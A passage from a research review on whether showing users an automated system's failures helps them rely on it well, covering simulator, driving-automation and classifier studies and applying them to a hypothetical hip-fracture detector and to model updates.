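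The size of the effects depends on how often the AI fails in the test. It was wrong on eight of 15 questions in the 2021 experiment, on eight of 30 cases in each of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks, and on four of 14 stroke assessments. Researchers include many errors so that each participant sees several. In a hospital where a detector is right 97% of the time, training could add at most three correct decisions per hundred cases, although each could matter a great deal to the patient.

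Most of the experiments were also too small to detect a gain of that size. The traffic-light experiment, with 50 people per group, was likely to detect only gains of at least 5 points. It would have needed about 170 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain.

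## Do drivers and plant operators act more safely after meeting edge cases?

People running a simulated plant have made fewer mistakes after experiencing an automation failure, but the reduction was mainly in mistakes of the same kind. The evidence on drivers is weaker. Drivers who know the limits of their car's automation tend to react sooner when it reaches one, but lessons that increased their knowledge have not clearly improved their decisions.

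Studies of drivers and plant operators measure what people do when a system reaches its limit. In most of the experiments on AI advice, people judged one case after another and saw the AI fail often. A driver or plant operator may instead work with a reliable system for an hour before it suddenly can no longer handle the situation. Researchers recreate this in a simulator and record whether people notice, how quickly they step in and whether they crash, which measures of team accuracy and error anticipation would miss.

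Much of the automation in these studies is far simpler than current AI. Cruise control has a fairly short list of limits, many of them in the owner's manual, but nobody could write a complete list for a language model. If people struggle to learn when cruise control fails, they will probably find it even harder to learn when an AI model fails.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then proposed a diagnosis and a repair. The students could check its output by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

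An operator can go wrong with such an aid in two ways:

- An **omission error** happens when the aid raises no alarm and the operator fails to notice the fault.
- A **commission error** happens when the operator follows a recommendation that is wrong.

Suppose a hospital used a program to flag urgent X-rays. A doctor who never looked at a fracture because the program hadn't flagged it would make an omission error. She would make a commission error if she treated an intact hip because the program had labeled the X-ray "fracture".

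All the students first spent a session learning to find and repair faults without the aid. The researchers then told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. These students kept a record of every fault, and the experimenter told them how well they had done, so they could not overlook the misses.

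The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Only told that the aid could fail | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute shortly before a fault, with no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
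| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little. The first real miss changed the behaviour of the students who had only been warned, and they then did about as well as the others. Everyone seems to need one surprise, and training can provide it safely. The groups were tiny, though. The 18% in the table is two people, and the researchers excluded one student.

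Learning about missed alarms did not help the students guard against wrong diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it. The students had good evidence that the alarm could fail, but every diagnosis in training had been correct, so they had no evidence that a diagnosis could be wrong.

Catching a missed alarm and catching a wrong diagnosis also call for different habits, so practice at one may not help with the other. An operator has to keep looking while everything seems fine to catch a missed alarm, but she catches a wrong diagnosis by looking up particular readings after the alarm has gone off.

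Bahner and colleagues report that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse pattern in 2006. Their trainees encountered wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. These trainees later verified diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible, but an exploratory analysis found no extra checking while the aid reported no fault.

This differs from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people carried their impressions of an assistant from one task to an unrelated one. The spacecraft students had hours of practice and knew the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions, which may have helped them judge each one separately. Doing so is desirable if one function really is more reliable than the other, but it becomes a problem when training leaves out a failure that matters.

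Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include the possible failures of every function. For the hip detector, a set containing only missed fractures might leave doctors no more careful about false alarms. This is a guess, because the detector has only one function and gives an output for every X-ray. A hospital could easily guard against the risk by adding a few false alarms to the set.

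### Does the effect of a single failure last?

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a newer version of the same simulator with 88 engineering students, who had all passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the main session, then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving another wrong diagnosis. The other half saw their first wrong diagnosis at the end.

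Two of the 44 students who had already met a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't (20.4%). The number of earlier correct diagnoses (five or 20) made no clear difference.

The researchers also tracked trust and checking in the students who worked through the longer session. Trust dropped sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had met the early failure checked more throughout the session, looking at 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others. Anyone who had measured only trust would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off. The session lasted two hours, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would still be checking after a month.

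Checking more readings doesn't always help users catch a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. Four had opened every necessary reading but couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

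A doctor could make the same mistake. A card about missed fractures may persuade her to open the X-ray every time, but if she expects to see an intact hip, she may still overlook a fracture. A card that tells her what to look for would help more.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research on this problem, is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft results support this for instructions, since most students who had only heard a warning missed the first silent fault. The conclusion also holds for training if "prevented" means eliminated, but one failure still produced a worthwhile fall from 20% to 5%.

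### Do drivers who know the limits react sooner?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead. It doesn't steer, and it may fail to detect a motorcycle, a stationary object or a car that isn't directly in front. Researchers call these situations edge-case events because the system can't handle them.

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, compared drivers with good and poor mental models of adaptive cruise control (ACC), meaning their understanding of what the system can do. They gave 231 people a four-question quiz about ACC and invited participants only from among the high and low scorers. The final groups had 39 drivers each.

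The researchers then widened the gap by showing the drivers with good scores a presentation that explained the system's limits with diagrams, while teaching the others only how to operate it. On a later test, the first group averaged 93% and the second 66%. On questions about limitations alone, they averaged 92% and 47%.

Each driver then spent about 40 minutes in a full-size car surrounded by a 360-degree screen. In three events, the system failed to detect something in its path. In one, the driver was following a car at 65 mph with the cruise control set to 70. The car ahead moved into the left lane, revealing a slow motorcycle. The system did not detect the motorcycle and accelerated. In most of the events, traffic in the left lane made it hard to swerve. The other two events involved a work zone and a car that drifted towards the shoulder.

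Among drivers who switched the system off, those with better mental models did so sooner, although the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.07). They also stayed farther from the obstacle (p = 0.04). Drivers with weak mental models had five collisions and the others had three, too few to show whether the groups differed. In each of the three events, drivers with higher test scores tended to react faster (correlations between −0.31 and −0.36). Test scores therefore accounted for only about 10% to 13% of the variation in reaction times.

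In a fourth event, the system did detect a slow car and began to brake. Drivers with strong mental models were again more likely to switch it off. Gaspar and colleagues point out that neither response was clearly safer, so this is weak evidence of underreliance at most.

Knowledge may not have caused the faster reactions. The researchers chose the groups partly by what people already knew, and 18 of the 39 drivers with strong mental models had driven with ACC before, compared with three of the 39 in the other group. Those 18 may have reacted faster because they were more used to ACC. The study also tested the effect of knowing about edge cases rather than meeting them, since the drivers in the strong group had mostly just read about them.

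### What do drivers learn from six months of ordinary use?

Most drivers get no training and learn as they go. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) looks at how much they learn this way. Thirty-seven people who had just bought their first car with ACC took a knowledge test six times over 24 weeks.

| | At the start | After 24 weeks |
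|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Questions about what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions about its limitations | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in their answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically significant. The drivers already knew what the system was for, and in half a year of driving they learned at most a little about its limits.

The researchers sorted the drivers into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The largest group, with 12 drivers, averaged only 67% on the test but rated their confidence at about 90%. Over the six months, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points while their scores had fallen by 3.6. Some of that fall comes from sorting drivers by their final scores, which tends to group together people who happened to do badly that day. The rise in confidence is more worrying. Someone who drives the same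 quiet highway every day for six months may come to believe that the system can handle everything.

Afterwards, 27 of the owners drove through the same simulated events as the drivers in the 2020 study. They reacted to the drifting car about as fast as the drivers with strong mental models, but more slowly than those drivers to the motorcycle. At the work zone, they didn't differ clearly from either earlier group. Carney and colleagues had not tested the owners' driving at the start, so nobody knows whether the six months made them any faster. Among these 27 drivers, knowledge scores did not predict reaction times. The link reappeared when the researchers pooled them with the earlier groups, which covered a much wider range of scores.

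Drivers therefore seem to learn the limits better from a presentation and a practice drive than from months of ordinary use. This supports showing users selected edge cases instead of waiting for users to run into them.

### Meeting rare events in a simulator

*Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing whether meeting edge cases helps drivers. Sixteen people with little or no experience of adaptive cruise control (ACC) drove in a simulator on four days, about a week apart. On each drive, everyone met three routine edge cases, such as fog or a line of slow traffic. Half also met two rarer ones, such as a lead car swerving in and out of the lane or an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The others passed harmless scenery instead, such as billboards.

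| | Routine events only | Routine and rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score (−30 to 15) | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Effort rating | 21.2 | 34.0 |
| Switched ACC off at routine edge cases | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| Switched ACC off at rare edge cases | | 20.3% |

The knowledge score rewards confident correct answers and heavily penalises confident mistakes. It rose over the four visits in both groups. Drivers who met the rare events scored higher, trusted the system less and found driving with it harder work.

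The study can't establish that the rare events taught the drivers more. The drivers first took the knowledge test after their first drive, and by then the group with rare events was already well ahead. It did not clearly improve faster after that. With eight people in each group, its members may have known more to begin with. They also met five edge cases per drive instead of three, so the number of events could matter as much as their rarity.

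The results for behaviour are less encouraging. Drivers who had met rare events switched the system off less often at routine events than drivers who hadn't, even though the researchers had chosen the routine events as situations beyond the system's limits. Fog may no longer have seemed worth reacting to after an oncoming car, or these drivers may have learned which situations the system could manage. Pradhan and colleagues say they can't tell why from the evidence. They also found no difference in how smoothly the two groups handled the car after switching the system off.

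This is relevant to Jin and colleagues' proposal to select edge cases by risk. A doctor who sees only catastrophic misses might decide that ordinary errors aren't worth checking for. Until someone tests whether this happens, including some milder cases would be a sensible precaution.

### Better knowledge without better decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) recruited 60 people for each of two training experiments in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity that also sponsored the three previous driving studies, published the work. The training covered ACC; lane keeping assistance, which nudges a drifting car back into its lane; and a system that combines ACC with continuous steering.

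In the first experiment, everyone watched a video about what the systems do and where they stop working reliably. One group saw only the video. A second also learned about drivers' failings, such as trusting the system too much or losing track of the road. A third also got feedback on a knowledge test, including the correct answers and a discussion of their mistakes.

Knowledge rose in all three groups. For ACC, scores rose from 62% to 91% in the group with feedback and from 70% to 82% in the group with only the video. But the final test used the same questions as the first, and the group with feedback had already seen the answers, so part of its advantage may come from remembering them.

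None of this improved the drivers' decisions in the simulator. They were supposed to switch a system off when it reached a limit and leave it on otherwise, and each group got between 68% and 72% of these decisions right. Reaction times did not clearly differ either. Drivers who switched the system off after it reached a limit took 9.8 seconds on average with the video alone, 10.5 seconds with the lesson on drivers' failings and 11.1 seconds with feedback.

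The second experiment compared ways of teaching the same material. Some participants watched a video, with or without practice questions. Others went to a test track, where they either rode as passengers or drove the car and met some of the systems' limits. The table gives the share of correct decisions across nine simulated scenarios, calculated from the published counts.

| Training | Correct decisions | Mean time to switch off ACC | Trust score |
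|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 71% | 8.2 s | 58.5 |
| Video with practice questions | 70% | 5.8 s | 66.0 |
| Test track, as a passenger | 67% | 5.6 s | 61.8 |
| Test track, as the driver | 68% | 10.0 s | 52.1 |

The people who drove on the track had experienced ACC's limits most directly. They ended up with the lowest trust, but their decisions were no better, and they were significantly slower to switch ACC off than those who had ridden as passengers or practised with a video.

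Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in the car might help in situations much like those in the training, such as sharp curves. Their results on curves are mixed. With the combined system, 29 of the 30 people trained on the track responded correctly to a sharp curve, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. With ACC, 18 of the track group and 19 of the video group did. Of the experiment's 28 collisions, 12 happened on this ACC curve, mostly because drivers expected the car to slow down by itself or didn't see the curve coming.

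These experiments don't rule out that training works. Neither had an untrained group, so they show only that no kind of training clearly beat another. They were also small. Even if every decision counted as an independent observation, the first experiment would have needed a difference of roughly 14 percentage points between two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The second would have needed a difference of about 11 points between video and the test track to have the same chance.

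The scoring was also odd, because in the first experiment the researchers counted it as a mistake to leave the systems on in the fog and the tunnel, even though they kept working perfectly there. A few drivers said afterwards that they had seen no reason to switch them off. On a real road, a driver who doubts the lane keeping can keep steering without pressing a button. In the second experiment, ACC did fail in one scenario, heavy traffic, and 90% of drivers responded correctly.

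But the lesson was meant to get drivers to act before something visibly went wrong. In the first experiment, only 43% switched ACC off in a dark tunnel, even though they had just learned that dark tunnels are a problem for it.

### Teaching the driver's responsibility instead

An alternative is to teach drivers less about what the system can't do and more about what they must always do, such as watching the road and being ready to take over. Researchers call this responsibility-focused training, as opposed to limitation-focused training. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeGuzman and Donmez found in 2022 that the two kinds of training worked about equally well for drivers' knowledge and how they intended to rely on the system. That study used videos and did not measure driving.

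In a later study, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) put drivers in a simulator with partial automation and a system that reminded them to keep their eyes on the road. One group learned about the automation's limitations, one learned about their responsibility as drivers, and one had no training.

Drivers with responsibility training and drivers with no training both took over faster than drivers with limitation training. When there was no sign of trouble ahead on the road, the responsibility group also took fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than either other group. DeGuzman and Donmez report further benefits of responsibility training for situations that the training had covered. For example, drivers spent more time looking at the cues that something was about to happen.

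This is the most serious evidence against teaching people a system's limits, because it includes the untrained group that the 2025 experiments lacked. Training people on those limits seems to have slowed them down.

It is unclear why it would do so. A driver who has learned a list of limits may spend time working out whether the present situation is on it, and may feel free to look away whenever it isn't. A driver who has learned to always be ready to take over doesn't have to recognise the situation first, which is one of the steps where edge-case training can fail.

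A single simulator study is limited evidence, and DeGuzman (2023), whose doctoral thesis includes it, calls the support for responsibility training preliminary. The study also taught people about limits rather than letting them experience a failure, a difference that determined the outcome in the spacecraft experiment with missed alarms.

The two approaches can also be combined. In the first of the 2025 experiments, participants who learned about both limitations and drivers' failings kept their lane more steadily than those given feedback, although their decisions were no better. For novice drivers, Wang (2024) recommends combining lessons on limitations with practice at spotting road hazards.

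For a doctor, the equivalent of responsibility training is "always read the X-ray yourself". This adds little work for a driver, who has to watch the road anyway, but it would use up much of the time the detector could save the doctor, so she has a stronger reason to learn where its errors are concentrated. Her work is also more like the spacecraft operators' than a driver's, because she usually has minutes rather than seconds and can consult her own evidence before accepting an output. Meeting a failure may therefore help her more than the disappointing results with drivers suggest.

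### Would drivers use such training?

Most drivers neither look for formal instruction nor get any, which limits how much training can help. Wang (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed standards for training people to use driving automation.

Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, studied what drivers would choose to use. In focus groups, owners of cars with partial automation said they had learned mostly by trial and error, in the car or with family and friends. They wanted to learn at their own pace and understand better how the technology worked, rather than have someone at the dealership demonstrate it.

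The researchers then asked people to drive a new electric car along a 107-mile route and to use its partial automation. Half of the drivers could watch a training video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the road. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Nobody told the drivers to use any of these materials.

More than 80% of people with access to the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. They were significantly more likely to report using these lessons than the video or the flip-book. An edge-case lesson might therefore reach more people if it appeared during use, a few minutes at a time, than if it were in a manual.

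The setting was favourable, however. The drivers knew they were in a study and thought the car was a prototype. The researchers had picked a route with light traffic and placed each lesson on a stretch where it seemed safe to listen, which a manufacturer couldn't easily do for every road. They also didn't test whether the people who completed the lessons drove more safely.

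## When do shown failures mislead users or go out of date?

Failure cards can mislead a doctor if she treats them as a representative sample of the detector's results, or if she assumes that the detector can be trusted on any case they don't show. They can also go out of date when the developer replaces the model, even if the new one is more accurate.

### How ten failures distort a 95% accuracy rate

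Suppose the hip detector is right on 950 of 1,000 X-rays, and a doctor sees ten of its 50 errors. She can learn almost nothing from them about how often the detector fails, because ten errors could be found just as easily for a far worse model. But she may still treat them as evidence about its accuracy.

Say she starts with an estimate of 90%, and holds it as firmly as if she had seen the detector get 18 of 20 X-rays right. If she counts each card like any other case, her new estimate is

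(18 + correct cases shown) / (20 + all cases shown)

| What she sees | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| No cards | 90% |
| Ten failures | 60% |
| Ten failures and ten successes | 70% |
| Ten failures and 190 successes | 95% |

Adding ten successes reverses only a third of the drop in her estimate, and 190 would take too long to study. Printing the rate on the first card is simpler: "These are ten of the 50 errors the detector made on 1,000 X-rays." Her estimate might also fall less than the formula implies. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study adjusted their beliefs only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If she did the same, her estimate would be 75%.

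An experiment in *To Err Is AI!* comes close to testing this. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right on eight reviews out of ten. Between two rounds of the task, 177 people had a lesson in which they looked for mistakes in the AI's answers and in the words it highlighted. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the lesson, so it looked much less accurate than it was.

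After the lesson, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have put people off. But participants' estimates of how many reviews in ten the AI would get right barely changed, from about 6.0 to 5.9. They had underestimated the AI from the start, and the lesson didn't correct this. The changes didn't differ significantly from those in a control group that had no lesson, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

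The kind of failure matters as well as the number. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked 225 people to judge an imaginary classifier that sorted 30 sentences from shoppers by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Each person saw one of five versions of the classifier and estimated how many sentences it got right.

| Errors | True accuracy | Average estimate |
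|---|---|---|
| Eight, on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Eight, on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Eight, on sentences that could fit either product | 73% | 78% |
| None, on a mixture of easy and hard sentences | 100% | 82% |
| None, on easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

Obvious errors probably lowered the estimates most because they come to mind most easily. The fourth row suggests that if all the successes added to a set of failures are difficult cases, users may doubt them too. But Papenmeier and colleagues' participants had to judge each answer themselves, while a card states the correct answer, so doubts about hard cases should matter less with cards.

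Telling people how accurate a model is seems to help. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people performed better when they knew the AI's accuracy than when they had to infer it from experience. They agreed less with a 90% accurate model when they were told it was 60% accurate. But knowing the overall accuracy is far from enough, since even people who knew the true figure of 90% were right only 65% of the time.

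Some EUCA participants also found an overall rate too general. Jin and colleagues quote P05, who wanted to know why the car was slowing down "in this particular case of driving". A card about Paget's disease should therefore give the detector's error rate on bones with the disease as well as its overall rate.

### Does it matter what users see first?

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photos of insects and other arthropods, each with a name from a simulated AI. The AI was right on 19 and wrong on 21. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

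The order in which participants saw the AI's correct names and its errors made no clear difference to the novices, who overestimated the AI either way, but it made a large difference to the experienced participants. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which barely recovered during the long run of correct names at the end. Eleven of the 27 said they had never trusted the system. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

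This is a concern for the hospital because doctors resemble the experienced group, and a set of only failures makes a bad first impression. Still, the AI was wrong more than half the time, so lasting distrust of it was reasonable. The same distrust would be a mistake with a detector that is right 95% of the time.

In a second experiment, early failures made people more careful but no better informed. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students used an AI search tool to check whether people in cooking videos had followed kitchen rules. Half of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and half involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples.

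Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first got fewer rules wrong, apparently because they relied more on what they saw themselves. But they underestimated the tool's accuracy on the things it recognised well, and were no better than the other students at estimating its accuracy on the things it was bad at. An edge case should teach people where to be wary, but these students became warier of the tool in general.

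More recent experiments have found much smaller effects of order. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two experiments with 713 people in all. Participants checked boxes that an imaginary AI had drawn around faces in blurred photos, and moved any that were in the wrong place. In the first experiment, the AI's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. Afterwards the three groups gave it almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness. People who saw most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult photos.

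One likely reason for the difference is that Pesenti and colleagues mixed errors with correct answers throughout, while the entomologists saw 21 errors in a row. If so, a hospital could avoid most of the problem by alternating failures and successes. Nourani, King and Ragan recommend showing both at the start, but they didn't test this.

Correcting a model's errors, rather than only seeing them, may also affect how users judge its accuracy. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people who gave an AI corrective feedback estimated its accuracy lower than people who only looked at its outputs. A lesson that has doctors correct the detector's mistakes should therefore end by reminding them of its error rate.

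### Is everything else safe?

A doctor who has studied ten failures may assume that the detector can handle any X-ray that doesn't resemble them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar mistake, the fallacy of composition, in which people see an AI do well on a narrow task and infer that it is also good at tasks that require untested abilities.

If no card shows a certain kind of case, the detector may do well on it, or nobody may have checked. The Adelaide team left hips with metal implants out of its data, so a set of cards drawn from that data would contain no failures on them. A doctor could easily conclude that the detector works well on hips with implants.

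Failures that nobody has found yet are often called unknown unknowns. They can survive even a large test. Suppose one X-ray in 2,000 shows a particular rare condition, and the detector is wrong on half of those. In a test on 4,577 hips, the size of the Adelaide validation set, the chance of seeing no such error is

(1 − 1/4,000)^4,577 ≈ 0.32

So the test would have about a one-in-three chance of missing the problem completely. Even if one error turned up, it would look like a fluke.

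Finding failures also takes a lot of labelled data. If the detector is wrong on 5% of X-rays, a hospital has to establish the correct answer for about 200 random X-rays to find ten errors. If a condition affects 1% of patients and the detector is wrong on half of those patients, finding ten such errors takes about 2,000 X-rays, unless the hospital's records already identify who has the condition. Some correct answers are known only after months of follow-up.

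The best remedy is to list what the developers tested as well as what failed. The list should include the number of cases, because finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence. If the detector makes no errors on 30 X-rays of some kind, its true error rate on that kind could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 X-rays, the limit falls to about 1%. A useful list might read "arthritis: 400 tested, 8 errors; metal implants: none tested". This won't reveal unknown failures, but the doctor can see where they are most likely.

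### Who chooses the cases?

A company that sells the detector has a reason to choose failures that make the detector look good, and it could do so without showing any false cards. Suppose the detector has made 100 errors, 60 of them on weakened bone. The company could pick ten of the other 40, such as images stored upside down, and buyers would conclude that the detector fails only on absurd inputs. The company could also set the risk threshold so high that hardly any case qualifies.

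The chance that a random draw of ten errors would include none of the 60 errors on weakened bone is about 1 in 20,000. A hospital could therefore ask for the full list of errors and draw the cases itself, or have an independent group draw them. But this only helps if the list is complete, and a company that doesn't want to find failures can test fewer difficult X-rays. The hospital would still need to check the detector on its own patients.

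### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, objects to the practice of explaining an AI's decision with similar cases from its training data. In one example, a system that predicts reoffending shows that its training data included ten people identical to the defendant, six of whom reoffended. Some of Dodge's four arguments also apply to edge cases.

Users disliked explanations by example in studies by Binns and colleagues and by Dodge's own group, rating them worst of four kinds, mainly for fairness. Dodge also cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. These results may not carry over to edge cases, because the defendant's six matching cases support the AI's answer, while an edge case gives the user a reason to question it. There is little evidence either way. Dodge notes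 that Keane and Kenny surveyed 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

Dodge also argues that similarity is a weak basis for reasoning from one case to another. A small difference can reverse a decision near the decision boundary but change nothing far from it. The data may also omit what matters most, as when two drivers have similar records but one of them drinks. This is a serious problem for local edge cases, which the system selects for their similarity to the current patient. A global set, which the doctor studies in advance, doesn't require measuring similarity, but she still has to judge which later patients resemble the cases on the cards.

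The third argument is that a few cases are too little evidence for a strong claim. The cases can even contradict the decision they are supposed to explain. In an earlier study by Dodge's group, this happened for 16% of the test data, where fewer than half of the people with identical features had the outcome the system predicted. Dodge accepts that a counterexample can disprove a claim, but notes that even a classifier with 99.9% accuracy gets some cases wrong. A failure card is easier to defend if it claims only that a certain kind of error happens, because a single real case can prove that.

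Dodge notes that developers may no longer have access to the training data, or may not be allowed to show it. A hospital can get around the first problem by taking edge cases from its own archive. Privacy is a bigger problem for edge cases than for ordinary examples, because unusual patients are easier to identify. Removing the name from a card may not protect an 85-year-old with Paget's disease who lives alone in a small town. To protect such patients, the hospital may have to leave out details that the doctor needs to understand the error.

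### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

Even a well-chosen set describes only one version of a model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when developers improve an AI that people have already learned to work with. An update is compatible with users' experience if the new model still gets right what the old one got right. A simple measure is

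compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

In the earlier example, an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of its 100 errors fall in a region of 120 cases. The doctor has learned to decide those 120 herself and is right on 90 of them. The developer then releases a new model that is right on 930 of the 1,000 cases. The new model corrects 50 of the old errors in the region and 10 elsewhere, but outside the region it gets 30 cases wrong that the old model got right.

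| | Correct in the region (120 cases) | Correct elsewhere (880 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Doctor with the old model | 90 | 840 | 930 |
| New model alone | 110 | 820 | 930 |
| Doctor with the new model and her old habit | 90 | 820 | 910 |

The model now gets 30 more cases right, but the doctor gets 20 fewer right. She still overrules it where it has become reliable, and she accepts its new errors because they occur where she has learned to trust it. The compatibility score is 870/900, or about 97%, so even a small number of new errors can do harm.

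Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI for 75 rounds, then did worse after an update contradicted what they had learned about it.

On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining didn't produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the quantity that training minimises:

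total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss from new errors

A larger λ makes the update more compatible but may reduce its accuracy. Microsoft reports that developers can gain some compatibility without a significant loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the method to individual users to improve this trade-off.

When keeping a new model compatible with the old one would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft recommends explaining to users how the model has changed. Edge cases could help. The most important ones to show would be serious errors that the old model didn't make, along with a note listing the old warnings that no longer apply.

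Announcing an update may also help. In Pesenti and colleagues' second experiment, three groups used an AI that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, and were then told it had been updated. In the next session it was 60% accurate for everyone, and all three groups agreed with it about equally often, so they seem to have started afresh. But they could see whether a box was in the right place, while a doctor can't always see whether an AI is right about a fracture. A doctor who starts afresh may also discard warnings that still apply.

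### Can the method keep up with language models?

Language models make these problems worse. Companies replace them every few months, often before anyone has had time to study a model's failures and teach people about them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) urge developers to tell users when a model changes so that they can adjust their expectations.

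Vafa and colleagues found that users also have difficulty predicting where a language model will fail. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) mentions the term "jagged technological frontier", which researchers coined in 2023 because GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that seemed similar.

Models' abilities are still uneven in 2026. GPT-5.5 failed most of the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers*, which people found easy, while current models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A user who assumes that a model able to prove such theorems can also solve the puzzles will be wrong. Newer models' failures may fall into fewer patterns, but users still need warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as models improve, their remaining errors become more convincing and so harder to notice.

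The *ClinEdge* tests showed that a system can answer the same question differently on different dates, so a failure on a card may have been a fluke. Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions once each. The model fails 2% of the time on 900 of them and half the time on the other 100. The test will produce about 68 errors, and about 18 of those will be flukes from the 900 questions the model rarely gets wrong.

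Repeating the failed questions is an easy way to filter these out. If the developer asks each of the 68 five more times and keeps only those that fail at least twice more, about 41 of the 50 real weaknesses will remain and almost none of the flukes. The developer can then write "wrong in four of six attempts" on the card, which is more informative than a single wrong answer. The other 50 weak questions, which the model happened to get right the first time, will still go unnoticed.

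Developers can also make a set last longer by keeping the questions and replacing the model's answers. The correct answer to a maths problem doesn't change when a new model comes out, so they can run the same questions on the new model and make new cards within hours. This works best for questions whose answers a program can check. Developers need to keep most of the questions private, as *ClinEdge* did, and add new ones, since they chose the old ones to expose the weaknesses of older models.

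### What better selection would leave unsolved

A hospital could fix several of these problems by changing what is on the cards. It could state the error rate, alternate failures with successes, draw cases from a complete list and repeat any test whose result might vary. None of this is expensive once the hospital has the correct answers.

Better selection can't help users anticipate failures that nobody has found, and it can't help much with errors that follow no pattern a person can recognise. Nor can it show doctors how a later version of the model will behave, so each card should name the version it applies to. When that version changes, the hospital should withdraw the card until someone has run the case again. To catch new failures, the hospital would have to keep checking a random sample of the detector's outputs for as long as it used the detector.
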